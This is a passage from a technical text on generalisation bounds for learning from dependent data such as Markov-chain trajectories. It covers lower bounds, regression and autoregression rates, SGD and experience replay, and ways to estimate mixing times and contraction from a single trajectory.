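The standard fix is to replace the jump with a ramp, as for the threshold loss earlier. Let the predictor output a score f(x) whose sign is its answer, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin yf(x) is positive when the answer is right. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of at least w, and linear in between. It is never below the 0-or-1 loss, so a bound on the ramp risk also bounds the error rate. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the ramp loss is 1/w-Lipschitz for a fixed label. With w = 0.1, this makes L ten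 times larger and the required sample a hundred times larger. The ramp loss also counts correct answers with margins between 0 and w as partial errors.

Truong also uses the ramp for neural networks, but for a different purpose. Its limited slope makes it possible to bound the complexity of the losses by the complexity of the scores. Bounds based on a spectral gap don't need the loss to be smooth in the state. Each layer multiplies the complexity term by 2L_j b_j + 1, where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's activation function and b_j limits the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron. Five layers with L_j = 1 and b_j = 2 give a factor of 3,125. At n = 10,000 the bound on the error rate is then far above 1, whether or not the data are dependent.

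The ramp loss can still jump where the label changes, because the ramp smooths only the prediction. On the binary-digit chain, let the label be +1 for x ≥ 1/2 and −1 for x < 1/2, and let f(x) = x − 0.4. As the state crosses 1/2 from below, the margin jumps from −0.1 to 0.1, and a ramp loss with w = 0.1 jumps from 1 to 0. The reply works if a gap in the state space separates the two classes. It also works if labels are random and their probabilities change gradually with the state, because the expected loss then has no jump.

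For some chains, a ramp is unnecessary. Suppose the labels are the same as before and each predictor answers +1 from some cut c upwards. If two copies of the binary-digit chain start anywhere and share their random digits, then after k steps at most one of the 2^k equally likely digit sequences puts them on opposite sides of c. From the first step on, the copies also share their leading digit and hence their label. Their expected 0-or-1 losses therefore differ by at most 2^(−k), and the after-effects add up to at most 2, the same as for a 1-Lipschitz loss.

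The whole class of cuts has no finite cover when distance is the largest difference between two cuts, but its errors are ordered. For example, a cut between 0.60 and 0.65 errs wherever the cut at 0.60 does, and only where the cut at 0.65 does. So if the training errors of the 20 cuts at multiples of 0.05, excluding 1/2, are within 0.05 of their risks, the training error of every cut is within 0.1 of its risk. This takes about 5,400 points from any starting state.

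## When dependence must cost data and when it does not

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, and several were loose for reasons unrelated to the data. To find out how much of the loss is unavoidable, we can study a chain that keeps its current state with probability 1 − κ at each step and otherwise redraws it from π. The sticky chain is the case where κ = 0.1 and π is a fair coin toss.

### What no method can recover

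With κ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the trajectory contains about 1,000 independent draws from π, give or take 30, and the other 9,000 or so states repeat the state before them. Someone with only the draws could simulate such a trajectory without knowing π, by tossing a biased coin to decide how long to repeat each draw. Anything that can be inferred about π from the 10,000 steps can therefore be inferred equally well from about 1,000 independent draws.

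This turns any lower bound for independent data into one for the trajectory. Suppose state 1 has probability either 0.51 or 0.49, and a learner must choose between the predictors "always 1" and "always 0". The wrong choice adds 0.02 to the error rate. The best rule is to follow the majority, which gives the wrong choice with probability 0.02 after 10,000 independent draws and 0.26 after 1,000.

The trajectory average does worse, with a variance-based effective sample size of 526, because it gives long visits more weight. If π is continuous, a learner can recognise repeats, delete them and weight the draws equally, which nearly doubles the effective sample size to 1,000. On the two-state chain, the learner cannot distinguish a redraw that returns the same state from no redraw. When π is a fair coin toss, the Fisher information, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimator, corresponds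 to 526 draws, so the plain average is already as good as possible for long trajectories.

The loss is unavoidable for this chain, but some chains with the same mixing time avoid it, such as the one that switches with probability 0.95. The argument shows that a guarantee cannot match the independent case if it depends on the chain only through its mixing time.

### Fresh noise and model error

A regression problem need not require much knowledge of π. Suppose each state x has a vector φ(x) of 20 features, and the label is

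Y_t = w*·φ(X_t) + ε_t,

where the noise ε_t has variance σ² and is drawn afresh at every step, even when the state stays the same. Least squares estimates w* with the error

ŵ − w* = (average of φ(X_t)φ(X_t)ᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of φ(X_t)ε_t).

The terms φ(X_t)ε_t have mean zero given the past and the present state, however similar the features are, so they are martingale differences. Their average therefore has the same variance as for independent data, and the excess risk is about 20σ²/10,000 = 0.002σ². Dependence affects only the matrix that multiplies this average. For normally distributed features on the keep-or-redraw chain, fluctuations in that matrix raise the excess risk by about 4 per cent.

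Now suppose that the linear model is wrong by a fixed function g of the state, with mean square r² under π, so that Y_t = w*·φ(X_t) + g(X_t) + ε_t. We take g to be uncorrelated with every feature, since least squares would absorb any other part into w*. The new terms φ(X_t)g(X_t) also have mean zero under π. But they are functions of the state, so a repeated state repeats its model error exactly. The variance of their average is 19 times what it would be for independent data. If the size of the model error is unrelated to the size of the features, the excess risk is about

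20σ²/10,000 + 20r²/526.

A model error with one nineteenth of the noise variance therefore has as large an effect as the noise. With independent data, the two would have equal effects only at equal variance.

A learner who sees the redraws could average the labels within each visit and weight all visits equally. This would reduce the second term to 20r²/1,000 but raise the first to about 20σ²/3,900, because the noisier averages from short visits would count as much as those from long ones.

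Noise that is correlated over time but independent of the inputs is an intermediate case. If the features have mean zero, the correlation of the products φ(X_t)ε_t at lag k is the correlation of the features times that of the noise. When both are 0.9^k, the products have correlation 0.81^k, and the effective sample size falls by a factor of 9.5. If the inputs are independent over time, the products are uncorrelated and there is no reduction.

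### The lower bounds for linear regression

Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, prove that this distinction holds in the worst case over chains. They consider stationary chains with finitely many states and mixing time at most τ, inputs of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and any method of estimation. Let σ² now be the mean squared error of the best linear predictor. If that error may depend on the state in any way, some problem in the class has an excess risk of at least

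c τσ²d/n, once n is at least of order d²τσ².

If the error is fresh noise independent of the state, the best achievable excess risk is of order σ²d/n, up to logarithmic factors, after a burn-in long enough for the data to cover every direction of the input.

The proof of the τσ²d/n bound uses a chain that is nearly the same as the keep-or-redraw chain. In one dimension, let the states be +1 and −1 and let the label always be 1. The predictor is wx, and the best w is the stationary mean of the state. Least squares estimates this mean by averaging the states along the trajectory. There is no label noise, so all the error is model error. On the sticky chain, the best w is 0 and the excess risk is the variance of the average, 1/526.

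For larger d, the chain has 2d states, one at each end of each of d perpendicular axes. At each step it moves with probability ε to another state chosen at random. Raising the probability of leaving one state to ε + δ changes the best coefficient on its axis by δ/(2ε + δ). But the trajectory contains only about nε/(2d) departures from that state. If δ/ε is below a small multiple of √(d/(nε)), trajectories from the original and altered chains can be coupled to coincide with probability at least 1/2. When they coincide, a method must give the same answer for two different targets. Its squared error is then of order d/(nε). This is the stated rate, because τ is of order 1/ε.

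Another theorem in the paper shows that dependence still affects the burn-in even when the noise is fresh. Suppose one coefficient matters only in a state with stationary probability 0.001. The keep-or-redraw chain with κ = 0.1 has probability 0.37 of not visiting that state in 10,000 steps, whereas 10,000 independent draws miss it with probability 0.00005. If the trajectory misses the state, no method can estimate the coefficient, even without noise.

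### Autoregression

Fresh noise is natural in forecasting, where the label is the next state and the noise is whatever the past could not predict. The simplest case is the autoregression

X_{t+1} = aX_t + ξ_t,

with independent normal noise of variance σ². Its states have correlation a^k at lag k, so at a = 0.9 estimating their mean costs the same factor of 19 as on the sticky chain. The least-squares estimate of a instead has a variance of about (1 − a²)/n, which shrinks as a approaches 1. A state has variance σ²/(1 − a²), so the excess risk of the forecast is

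(1 − a²)/n × σ²/(1 − a²) = σ²/n, whatever the value of a.

| a | n_eff for the mean, n = 10,000 | Standard error of the estimated a | Excess forecasting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | σ²/n |
| 0.9 | 526 | 0.0044 | σ²/n |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.0014 | σ²/n |

Slow mixing helps with estimating a because it spreads the states out, while the noise in each step stays the same size. If the model also has an intercept c, the mean can be hard to estimate even when forecasting is easy. The forecast then has two coefficients and an excess risk of 2σ²/n. The long-run mean is c/(1 − a), so for a = 0.9 an error in c causes an error ten times as large in the mean, but only an equal error in the one-step forecast.

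Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, prove this for vector-valued states, X_{t+1} = AX_t + ξ_t, started at zero. They require the eigenvalues of A to have absolute value at most 1, which includes random walks that never settle down. Let Γ_k be the covariance of the state after k steps, divided by the noise variance, and λ_min(Γ_k) its smallest eigenvalue. Up to logarithmic factors, the largest error of the estimated A in any direction is then at most of order

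√( d / (n λ_min(Γ_k)) ),

for any block length k up to about n/d. A more spread-out state makes λ_min larger and the error smaller. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for matrices that rotate the state and shrink it slightly. In one dimension the error is of order √((1 − a)/n) for positive a well below 1 and of order 1/n at a = 1. For a above 1, where the state grows exponentially, the error shrinks exponentially.

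A more general theorem in the paper extends the result from the autoregression to any sequence of inputs, provided the linear model is correct and has martingale noise. The only condition on the inputs is that, whatever has happened so far, each fixed combination of the features exceeds some threshold in absolute value with probability at least p, on average over the next k steps. This is called a small-ball condition because it limits how often the combination can fall in a small ball around zero. It does not limit how often the inputs are unusually large, because large inputs only make estimation easier.

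The binary-digit chain satisfies this condition, although it never mixes in total variation. From state x, it moves to x/2 + 1/4 plus noise of ±1/4, so a straight line is a correct model. After two steps from any start, the state is equally likely to be at any of four points, spaced 1/4 apart, and a line that is not zero everywhere is zero at no more than one of them.

The constants in the general theorem are large. For the keep-or-redraw chain with 20 normally distributed features, a threshold of one standard deviation and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem applies only after about a million steps. The direct calculation showed that least squares already behaves almost as it would on independent data at n = 10,000.

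*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extends the result to systems whose next state depends on the last p states. With N trajectories of length T, the squared error of the estimated coefficients is of order pd²/(NT) up to logarithms. The naive benchmark is larger by a factor of p or 1/(1 − ρ), whichever is greater, where ρ measures how slowly the influence of past states fades.

### Trajectory hypercontractivity

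Nothing in the argument for fresh noise requires the model to be linear. Suppose Y_t = f*(X_t) + W_t, where f* belongs to the class and the W_t are martingale differences. For any other predictor f in the class, the difference in squared error at time t is

(Y_t − f(X_t))² − (Y_t − f*(X_t))² = (f(X_t) − f*(X_t))² − 2W_t (f(X_t) − f*(X_t)).

The least-squares predictor has the lowest total error on the trajectory, so its average squared term is at most the average of the term with W_t, which consists of martingale differences for each fixed f. This bounds the predictor's distance from f* on the visited states, but it could still be far from f* elsewhere. To rule this out, it is enough to show that the mean squared distance along the trajectory is not much smaller than the true one, even if it is much larger.

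The danger is greatest for functions that are zero almost everywhere and large in a rare set of states. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, limit these by a condition they call trajectory hypercontractivity. It requires constants C and α, with α between 1 and 2, such that

average of E[f(X_t)⁴] ≤ C (average of E[f(X_t)²])^α

for all differences f between a member of the class and f*, where the averages run over the n time points. A function equal to 1 on a set of probability q and 0 elsewhere has the same mean square and mean fourth power, namely q. With α = 2, it forces C to be at least 1/q. For a chain with finitely many states, the condition holds with α = 2 and C = 1/μ, where μ is the smallest probability that any state has at any time.

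Their main theorem assumes that the differences are bounded by B and that shrinking any of them towards zero gives another member of the set. It bounds the expected excess risk on a fresh trajectory by

8M + r² + B² N_r exp( −n r^(4−2α) / (8C‖Γ‖²) ).

M measures how well the class can fit the noise and has the same order as for independent data. N_r is the number of functions needed to cover the differences of size r. ‖Γ‖ summarises the dependence between all pairs of times in total variation. If α = 2, the exponent does not depend on r, and the last term decays exponentially in n. Dependence then determines the length of the burn-in but not the eventual rate. If α = 1, which holds for every bounded class, the exponent contains nr². The exponential is small only when r² is at least of order ‖Γ‖²/n, so dependence again affects the leading term.

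For the sticky chain started in π, C is 2 and ‖Γ‖² is about 380. Even if the cover contains a single function and B = 1, the last term does not fall below 1/n until n is about 68,000. For stable linear systems, the guaranteed burn-in grows like 1/(1 − ρ)⁴, where ρ is the rate at which powers of A shrink. This is far longer than the roughly d/(1 − ρ) steps that Simchowitz and colleagues need. But the theorem also covers nonlinear classes, and it can be applied to systems that pass AX_t through a known nonlinear function before adding noise. It also holds for chains that mix more slowly than geometrically, as long as ‖Γ‖² grows more slowly than n by a margin that depends on the class.

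### Square loss without a correct model

Even when no predictor in the class equals the conditional mean, it is possible to confine the mixing time to the burn-in. The correlation between model errors, however, stays in the leading term. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, prove that the excess risk of least squares is then at most of order

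s² (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where s² is the largest long-run variance, over all directions, of the error times the features, after rescaling the features to have unit covariance. In the example with 20 features, s² = σ² + 19r², which reproduces the cost calculated above. The theorem needs β-mixing and at least four moments, and enough blocks to cover the number of features.

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to blocks of length k, as did the proofs of some earlier block bounds. The block length then affects only a term of order k/n, which becomes negligible compared with the leading term of order 1/√n.

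In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) extend this to nonlinear classes on stationary β-mixing data. If d parameters describe the class, the excess risk is again of order s²(d + ln(1/δ))/n, where s² is now the largest long-run variance of the product of the error and a normalised difference between predictors close to the best one. The class must be weakly sub-Gaussian, meaning that a function with a small mean square also has small higher moments, though the two may shrink at different rates. Bounded smooth functions, for which the rates do differ, meet this condition, as do finite classes and classes that depend smoothly on finitely many parameters.

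The class must also either be convex or contain the conditional mean. Otherwise empirical risk minimisation can converge slowly even on independent data, because two very different predictors may be almost equally good. A modified estimator that also searches over mixtures of predictors removes this restriction.

The burn-in remains long, and for a correct linear model with bounded inputs and noise, it grows with the square of the block length. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the sticky chain's mixing requires blocks of 70 steps. The burn-in for a model with 20 features is then more than 100,000 steps, even if every other factor in the condition equals 1.

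These theorems bound the excess risk over the best predictor, but even when that excess is small, the training error can be an inaccurate estimate of the risk. Suppose the noise on the keep-or-redraw chain is fresh, but its variance depends on the state. Least squares still avoids losing a factor of 19, though s² now gives more weight to noise where the features are large. The training error, however, includes an average of the noise variance over the visited states, and the effective sample size for that average is 526.

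### Training in the order of the data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the coefficients after each example, taking a small step of size α to reduce the error on that example. On a trajectory, it can use the data less efficiently than least squares. Bresler and colleagues prove that with fresh noise and a constant step size, SGD's excess risk can be of order ατσ²d/n, even after averaging the coefficients over the second half of the run.

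A chain that moves among d perpendicular inputs and stays at each for about τ steps shows why. The coefficient for an input changes only during visits to that input. When a visit ends, the coefficient has noise with variance of order ασ², and it keeps its value until the next visit, about dτ steps later. The average over n steps therefore includes only about n/(dτ) separate values of each coefficient.

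With model error, SGD's average coefficient does not converge to the right answer. In the paper's example, the input is 1/2 or −1 with equal probability and the label is always 1/2. The best coefficient is −0.2, but SGD moves towards 1 while the input is 1/2 and towards −0.5 while it is −1. If the chain stays at each input for a long time, the average is close to 0.25.

One remedy is to train on only one state in every K, with K a multiple of τ ln n. The paper shows that this reaches the best possible rate in the presence of model error, up to logarithmic factors, but those factors matter. With the suggested constant, K is 469 for the sticky chain, which leaves 21 of the 10,000 states. For fresh noise, the authors instead run K copies of SGD side by side, each on its own widely spaced states, and average the results. This uses all the data and reduces the noise term to order σ²d/n.

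Experience replay is a technique from reinforcement learning that stores recent examples and trains on them in random order. The paper analyses it for inputs that change slowly,

X_{t+1} = √(1 − ε²) X_t + εG_{t+1},

where the G_t are independent normal vectors, and the labels follow a correct linear model with fresh noise. Successive inputs are so similar that each step of SGD mostly repeats the previous correction, and removing the initial error takes about d/ε² steps. The replay version divides the trajectory into long buffers, discards the start of each so that the buffers are nearly independent, and samples at random from the rest. It needs only about d/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors.

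The theorem requires buffers of at least 1/ε⁷ states and a dimension of order at least the fourth power of the buffer length. Even at the largest permitted ε, 0.21, the dimension must be about 10¹⁹. A simulation with d = 10, ε = 0.01 and buffers of 10,000 states, averaged over 100 runs, provides better evidence. The error began to fall much earlier under replay than under plain SGD, and after about 50,000 steps the remaining initial error was smaller than the error due to noise. Replay makes up for a weakness of SGD rather than a shortage of information, because the exact least-squares solution does not depend on the order of the examples. The noise term in the replay bound is still larger than σ²d/n by a factor of about √τ.

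### Classification

For classification, Shihab and colleagues state that any method's excess error rate is at least of order √(t_mix/n) in the worst case over stationary reversible chains of inputs and labels. Their printed proof has a gap. It accounts only for the information that the inputs give about the competing hypotheses, but the labels in its construction also depend on the hypothesis and give much more information.

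The keep-or-redraw chain proves that the bound is correct. Suppose the chain keeps or redraws the whole example, including its label, and the label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + η or 1/2 − η. Choosing the wrong constant prediction raises the error rate by 2η, and about κn separate labels are too few to identify the right choice reliably if η is of order 1/√(κn). With 1,000 separate labels and the least favourable η, the expected excess error rate is about 0.0054, compared with 0.0017 for 10,000 independent labels.

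This bound also depends on labels that repeat. If the chain draws a fresh label at every step, all 10,000 labels count, and the lower figure applies. More generally, suppose the class contains a predictor that is the best choice in every state. Then any other predictor has nonnegative expected extra loss given the state, and the rest of the difference in loss is a martingale difference. The difference splits the same way for square loss, which is the only loss the theorems above cover.

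Shihab and colleagues also analyse bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. They argue that its excess error rate grows like t_mix/√n, which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √t_mix. In their simulations, with 50,000 steps of an autoregression and 50 repetitions, the excess error rate of bagging rose from 0.030 to 0.457 as the mixing time rose from 1 to 200. This 15-fold increase is close to the factor of √200 ≈ 14 expected from growth proportional to √t_mix, and far below the factor of 200 implied by t_mix/√n.

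Their alternative divides the data into about t_mix groups of neighbouring examples and trains separate classifiers on each. Its excess error rate was only 0.053 at a mixing time of 200, so grouping helped in this experiment. But the theorem behind it requires n to be much larger than t_mix³ ln n, which is more than a million steps at a mixing time of 50. The theorem also assumes that the votes of different groups are nearly uncorrelated.

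## Estimating mixing and contraction from the same trajectory

Every bound so far contains a constant that the learner does not know, such as κ, t_mix, a spectral gap or β(k). The learner can try to estimate it from the trajectory, which is easy on the sticky chain because κ is twice the switching probability. About 500 switches in 10,000 steps give an estimate of 0.1 for κ, with a standard error of 0.004. A learner who allows a failure probability of 0.025 for the estimate can take κ to be at least 0.091. Allowing the other 0.025 for the single-state martingale bound gives a margin of 0.15 for one predictor, compared with 0.12 for a learner who knows κ.

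This calculation assumes that the chain has only two states. Suppose there is a third, which the chain enters from either of the others with probability one in a million per step and leaves with the same probability. A trajectory of 10,000 steps from state 0 never reaches it with probability 0.99. The data then look like data from the sticky chain, and the learner again estimates κ = 0.1, but the true κ is 0.000002. In the long run the chain spends half its time in the third state, so a predictor that is wrong only in that state has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.5.

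A better estimator cannot fix this. A coupling makes the two chains produce the same trajectory with probability 0.99, so any procedure gives the same answer on both with at least that probability. If a 95 per cent confidence interval for κ is valid on both chains, then on the ordinary sticky chain it must contain the other chain's value, 0.000002, at least 94 per cent of the time. A useful interval needs outside information, such as a complete list of the states or a limit on how long the chain can stay away from a given state.

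### Counting transitions

When the state space is finite, the learner can estimate the transition kernel by counting the transitions between each pair of states and dividing by the number of visits to the state they leave. For reversible chains, *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2017), by Hsu, Kontorovich, Szepesvári and colleagues, estimates the spectral gap from one trajectory. Reversibility helps because the kernel can then be rescaled into a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues, and an error in a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most the size of the error.

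The estimate is correct to within a constant factor after about 1/(γ* π_min) steps, ignoring logarithms, where π_min is the smallest stationary probability. That is 20 steps for the sticky chain and two million for the chain with the third state. If all N states are equally likely, precise estimation requires at least order N/γ* steps, so the method is close to the best possible. Hsu and colleagues also give the first confidence interval for the mixing time that can be computed from the trajectory alone.

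Without reversibility, small errors in the estimated kernel can cause large errors in its eigenvalues. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022), in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, estimate Paulin's pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps instead. Their estimator applies the definition to the estimated kernel, but only for numbers of steps k up to some limit K. Leaving out larger k changes the result by at most 1/K, because the definition divides a gap of at most 1 by k. They prove that a trajectory of order 1/(γ_ps π_min) steps, again up to logarithms, is necessary and sufficient to estimate γ_ps within a constant relative error.

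A spectral gap determines the mixing time only up to a factor that can grow with the number of states. Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, avoids this factor by using Dobrushin coefficients. Let θ_s be the coefficient for s steps at once, and let g be the largest value of (1 − θ_s)/s over all s. Then

1/(2g) ≤ t_mix ≤ (1 + ln 4)/g.

For the lower limit, θ_s is at most 1/2 at s = t_mix, so g is at least 1/(2 t_mix). For the upper limit, take the s that attains the maximum. Every s steps multiply the distance between two copies by at most θ_s, so about ln 4/(1 − θ_s) rounds of s steps are enough to bring it below 1/4. Rounding up to a whole number of rounds adds at most s steps, and s is at most 1/g. For the sticky chain, g is 0.1, so the limits on t_mix are 5 and 24, and its true value is 7. For the walker on the 3 × 3 grid, one step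 gives 0 and two steps give 1/6.

The learner estimates θ_s by applying the same counts to every s-th state. The error in g is at most 1/S, where S is the largest s tried, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the least visited state, which the learner can observe. If the list includes the third state but the trajectory never visits it, that number is zero and the interval is, correctly, infinitely wide.

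Wolfer's guarantee for estimating t_mix within a factor of 3 requires order N t_mix²/π_min steps, up to logarithms. With the third state, t_mix is about 350,000, so the guarantee requires more than a trillion steps, compared with two million for the spectral gap. Wolfer leaves open whether the factor N is necessary.

Other dependence measures are also hard to estimate. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves lower bounds on the data needed to estimate the average mixing time from one stationary trajectory that nearly match what known methods achieve. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) concerns the sum of the φ-mixing coefficients, which appears in several martingale bounds. Strong consistency means that the estimate converges to the true value along almost every trajectory, but it does not by itself provide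 an error bar at n = 10,000.

### An empirical PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a learner who chooses a probability distribution ρ over the predictors and draws one from it for each use. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes another distribution μ, called the prior. The bound holds for every ρ at once and includes a penalty that increases with the relative entropy KL(ρ, μ). If μ is uniform over M predictors and ρ puts all its weight on one, the relative entropy is ln M, as in the union bound. The penalty is smaller if the prior gives that predictor more weight.

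Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, assume that the inputs form a stationary chain with γ_ps > 0 and that each label depends only on the current input. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ between 0 and n/10 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(h)] + 2λ(1 + 1/(nγ_ps))/(n − 10λ) + (KL(ρ, μ) + ln(1/δ))/(λγ_ps),

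where E_ρ is the average over predictors drawn from ρ. The proof starts from Paulin's Bernstein inequality, which bounds the expected exponential of the gap R(h) − R̂(h) for each predictor. The authors average this bound over the prior. For any function f of the predictor, the average of f under ρ exceeds the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under μ by at most KL(ρ, μ). This inequality carries the result from the prior to every ρ simultaneously, so the proof needs no union bound over predictors.

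The effective sample size, nγ_ps, is 1,900 for the sticky chain, but the bound has larger constants than Hoeffding's inequality. At 95 per cent confidence and with the best λ, the margin is 0.13 for one predictor and 0.26 for a thousand, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with 1,900 independent examples would give 0.028 for one. Part of the gap arises because the proof bounds the variance of the loss by 1. Using the true maximum of 1/4 reduces the two margins to 0.072 and 0.15.

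The empirical version of the bound replaces 1/γ_ps in the last term with (1 + ε)/γ̂_ps, where γ̂_ps is the estimate from transition counts and ε is the relative error allowed in it. The failure probability then increases by the probability that the relative error exceeds ε. The margin is now computable, but the added failure probability is not, because the available bound on it depends on γ_ps and π_min. On the chain with the third state, the formula would usually give a plausible but wrong margin.

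Their experiments use between 4 and 100 states, trajectories of 10 to 10,000 steps, and one threshold classifier per state. The chains range from independent draws to a chain that leaves two of its states with probabilities of only 0.01 and 0.001. On short trajectories, the estimated gap was inaccurate, but the bound was above 1 even with the true gap. On longer ones, the empirical bound was nearly the same as the bound with the true gap, except when the gap was very small.

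These results are stronger evidence for the estimator than for the stated confidence. Most of the plotted values come from a single trajectory, so they cannot show how often the bound fails. The experiments also use ε = 0.1/n^(1/3), which is about 0.005 at n = 10,000. The theoretical limit on the added failure probability is a large factor times exp(−a). With this ε, a is at most 0.22, so exp(−a) is at least 0.8 and the limit is uninformative at the sample sizes tested.

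If the state space is infinite, π_min is zero and estimating the gap requires a model of the chain. Karagulyan and Alquier study the autoregression X_{t+1} = aX_t + ε_t, where the noise ε_t is normal with variance 1. Its mixing time is infinite, but γ_ps is 1 − a², the reciprocal of the variance of a state, so the learner can estimate it from the average squared state. For a = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the typical relative error is about 2 per cent. The guaranteed error bound at 95 per cent confidence is 169 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take nearly three million steps.

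### Chains with infinite memory

In many sequences the next observation depends on more than the present one. Alquier and Doukhan (2026), in *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory*, allow it to depend on the entire past. They measure the dependence with one influence coefficient a_j for each lag j. If two pasts u and v lead to next-state distributions P_u and P_v, the coefficients must satisfy

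W_1(P_u, P_v) ≤ a_1 d(u_1, v_1) + a_2 d(u_2, v_2) + ...,

where u_j is the state j steps ago. So a_j limits how far a change at lag j alone can move the distribution of the next state. The contraction margin is

Δ = 1 − (a_1 + a_2 + ...),

and the theory requires it to be positive. A Markov chain has only a_1, and Δ is then the contraction rate κ.

The simplest example is a keep-or-redraw chain with a longer memory, which copies the state from j steps ago with probability a_j and otherwise redraws. The sticky chain is the case a_1 = 0.9. Copying the last state with probability 0.5 and the one before it with probability 0.4 gives the same margin of 0.1.

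The main inequality extends the single-state martingale bound. Suppose the process is stationary, no two states are more than D apart, and a function F of the trajectory changes by at most c_t per unit of distance when X_t changes. Then

P(|F − E[F]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2Δ²ε² / (D² Σ c_t²) ).

For the empirical risk with an L-Lipschitz loss, c_t is L/n and the effective sample size is nΔ². The new step in the proof bounds how far a disturbance spreads. Let r_k be the effect of a unit change after k steps, with r_0 = 1. The change reaches a state through all the earlier states it has affected, so r_k is at most a_1 r_{k−1} + a_2 r_{k−2} + ... + a_k r_0. Summing over k shows that the total effect is at most 1 plus (1 − Δ) times itself, so it is at most 1/Δ. The proof also has to show that the effect of the unobserved past before X_1 dies out over time, which follows from the same recursion.

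A positive margin is a strong requirement when there are several lags. For example, suppose the next state of a binary process is 1 with probability 0.8 if the last two states differ and 0.2 if they agree. Changing either of those two states changes this probability by 0.6, so the influences add up to 1.2 and the theorem does not apply. Yet the effect of the past fades quickly, because whatever the past, each of the four possible pairs of next two states has probability at least 0.04.

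For a finite alphabet, Alquier and Doukhan estimate Δ from transition counts. They choose a number of lags K and treat each string of K consecutive symbols as a context. For each context, they count how often each symbol follows it. The estimate of a_j is the largest total variation distance between the estimated next-symbol distributions of two contexts that differ only at lag j. The estimate Δ̂ is 1 minus the sum of these, or zero if the sum exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − η,

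|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ 2K √( H/(2C_min) ) + (2K + 1)(a_{K+1} + a_{K+2} + ...),

where C_min is the number of occurrences of the rarest context and H is a logarithm that grows with K and 1/η. More lags reduce the second term but make the rarest context rarer.

On the sticky chain with K = 1 and η = 0.05, the first term is 0.077 and the second is zero. For a learner who doesn't know the length of the memory, the paper sets K to the square root of ln n, rounded down, which gives K = 3 at n = 10,000. The contexts 010 and 101 then occur only about 12 times each, and with probability 0.78 at least one of them is never followed by a switch. When that happens, the estimates of a_1, a_2 and a_3 are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to more than 1, so the estimated margin is zero and the empirical bound is infinite. With a million steps the estimated margin would be roughly 0.08, although the theoretical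 limit on its error is still 0.55.

The final bound uses Δ̂ divided by a fixed safety factor 1 + s, with s between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. It doesn't use that error limit, because the limit contains the unknown influences beyond lag K. If Δ̂ is within a fraction s/2 of Δ, then Δ̂/(1 + s) is below Δ, and substituting it into the inequality gives a valid margin. As n grows, this margin approaches 1 + s times the margin for a learner who knows Δ. The estimate may converge arbitrarily slowly, provided that the probability of an error of any fixed size eventually falls faster than every power of 1/n.

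Convergence can be slow. If the influences shrink like j^(−4), the error bound is of order 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the amount of data. For states in a continuous cube, the influence estimates come from derivatives of a smoothed conditional density and converge even more slowly.

The guarantee holds only beyond a sample size that depends on the unknown process, so the learner cannot tell whether the trajectory is long enough. The chain with the third state satisfies all the assumptions, but with K = 1 and 10,000 steps the estimate is usually near 0.1 instead of 0.000002, and a safety factor of at most 2 is too small to correct the error. Alquier and Doukhan acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee below the required sample size. They report no experiments.

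### Estimating the variance but not the mixing

Some methods estimate only the variance from the trajectory. For independent data, an empirical Bernstein bound replaces the unknown variance of the loss with the sample variance, but has a larger term of order 1/n. Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, combine this with Yu's blocks, for averages of vectors as well as numbers. They estimate the variance of the block averages from the trajectory, so the leading term of their bound reflects how correlated the data actually are. The learner must still know β at the block length.

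According to the paper, slow mixing then matters mainly in the term of order 1/n. At moderate n that term can dominate. With blocks of 75 steps on the sticky chain, the leading term is 0.10, but the 1/n term is 0.42 because it multiplies the block length by 22 and by a logarithm. The version with a known variance has much smaller constants and gives a total of 0.13.

### Regeneration times

Regeneration methods do not need an estimate of a mixing constant. A regeneration time is a time at which the process restarts independently of its past. In a chain with countably many states, every visit to a fixed state is a regeneration time. The stretches between visits, called cycles, are independent and identically distributed, so the theory for independent data applies to whole cycles. On a continuous space, the chain may never return to the same state. The standard solution is to find a set of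 states whose transition distributions share a common part, as in Doeblin's condition, and to toss a coin at each visit to that set to decide whether the chain regenerates. The learner then has to know the set and the size of the common part.

Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, use the fact that the risk equals the expected total loss in a cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle. For each cycle, the length times R(h) minus the total loss therefore has mean zero, and its absolute value is at most the length. Let R̂(h) be the average loss over the completed cycles, and choose a cut-off length u. With probability at least 1 − δ,

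|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ [3√(H ln(J/δ)) + 2u(ln(J/δ) + 1) + T + M b(u)] / D.

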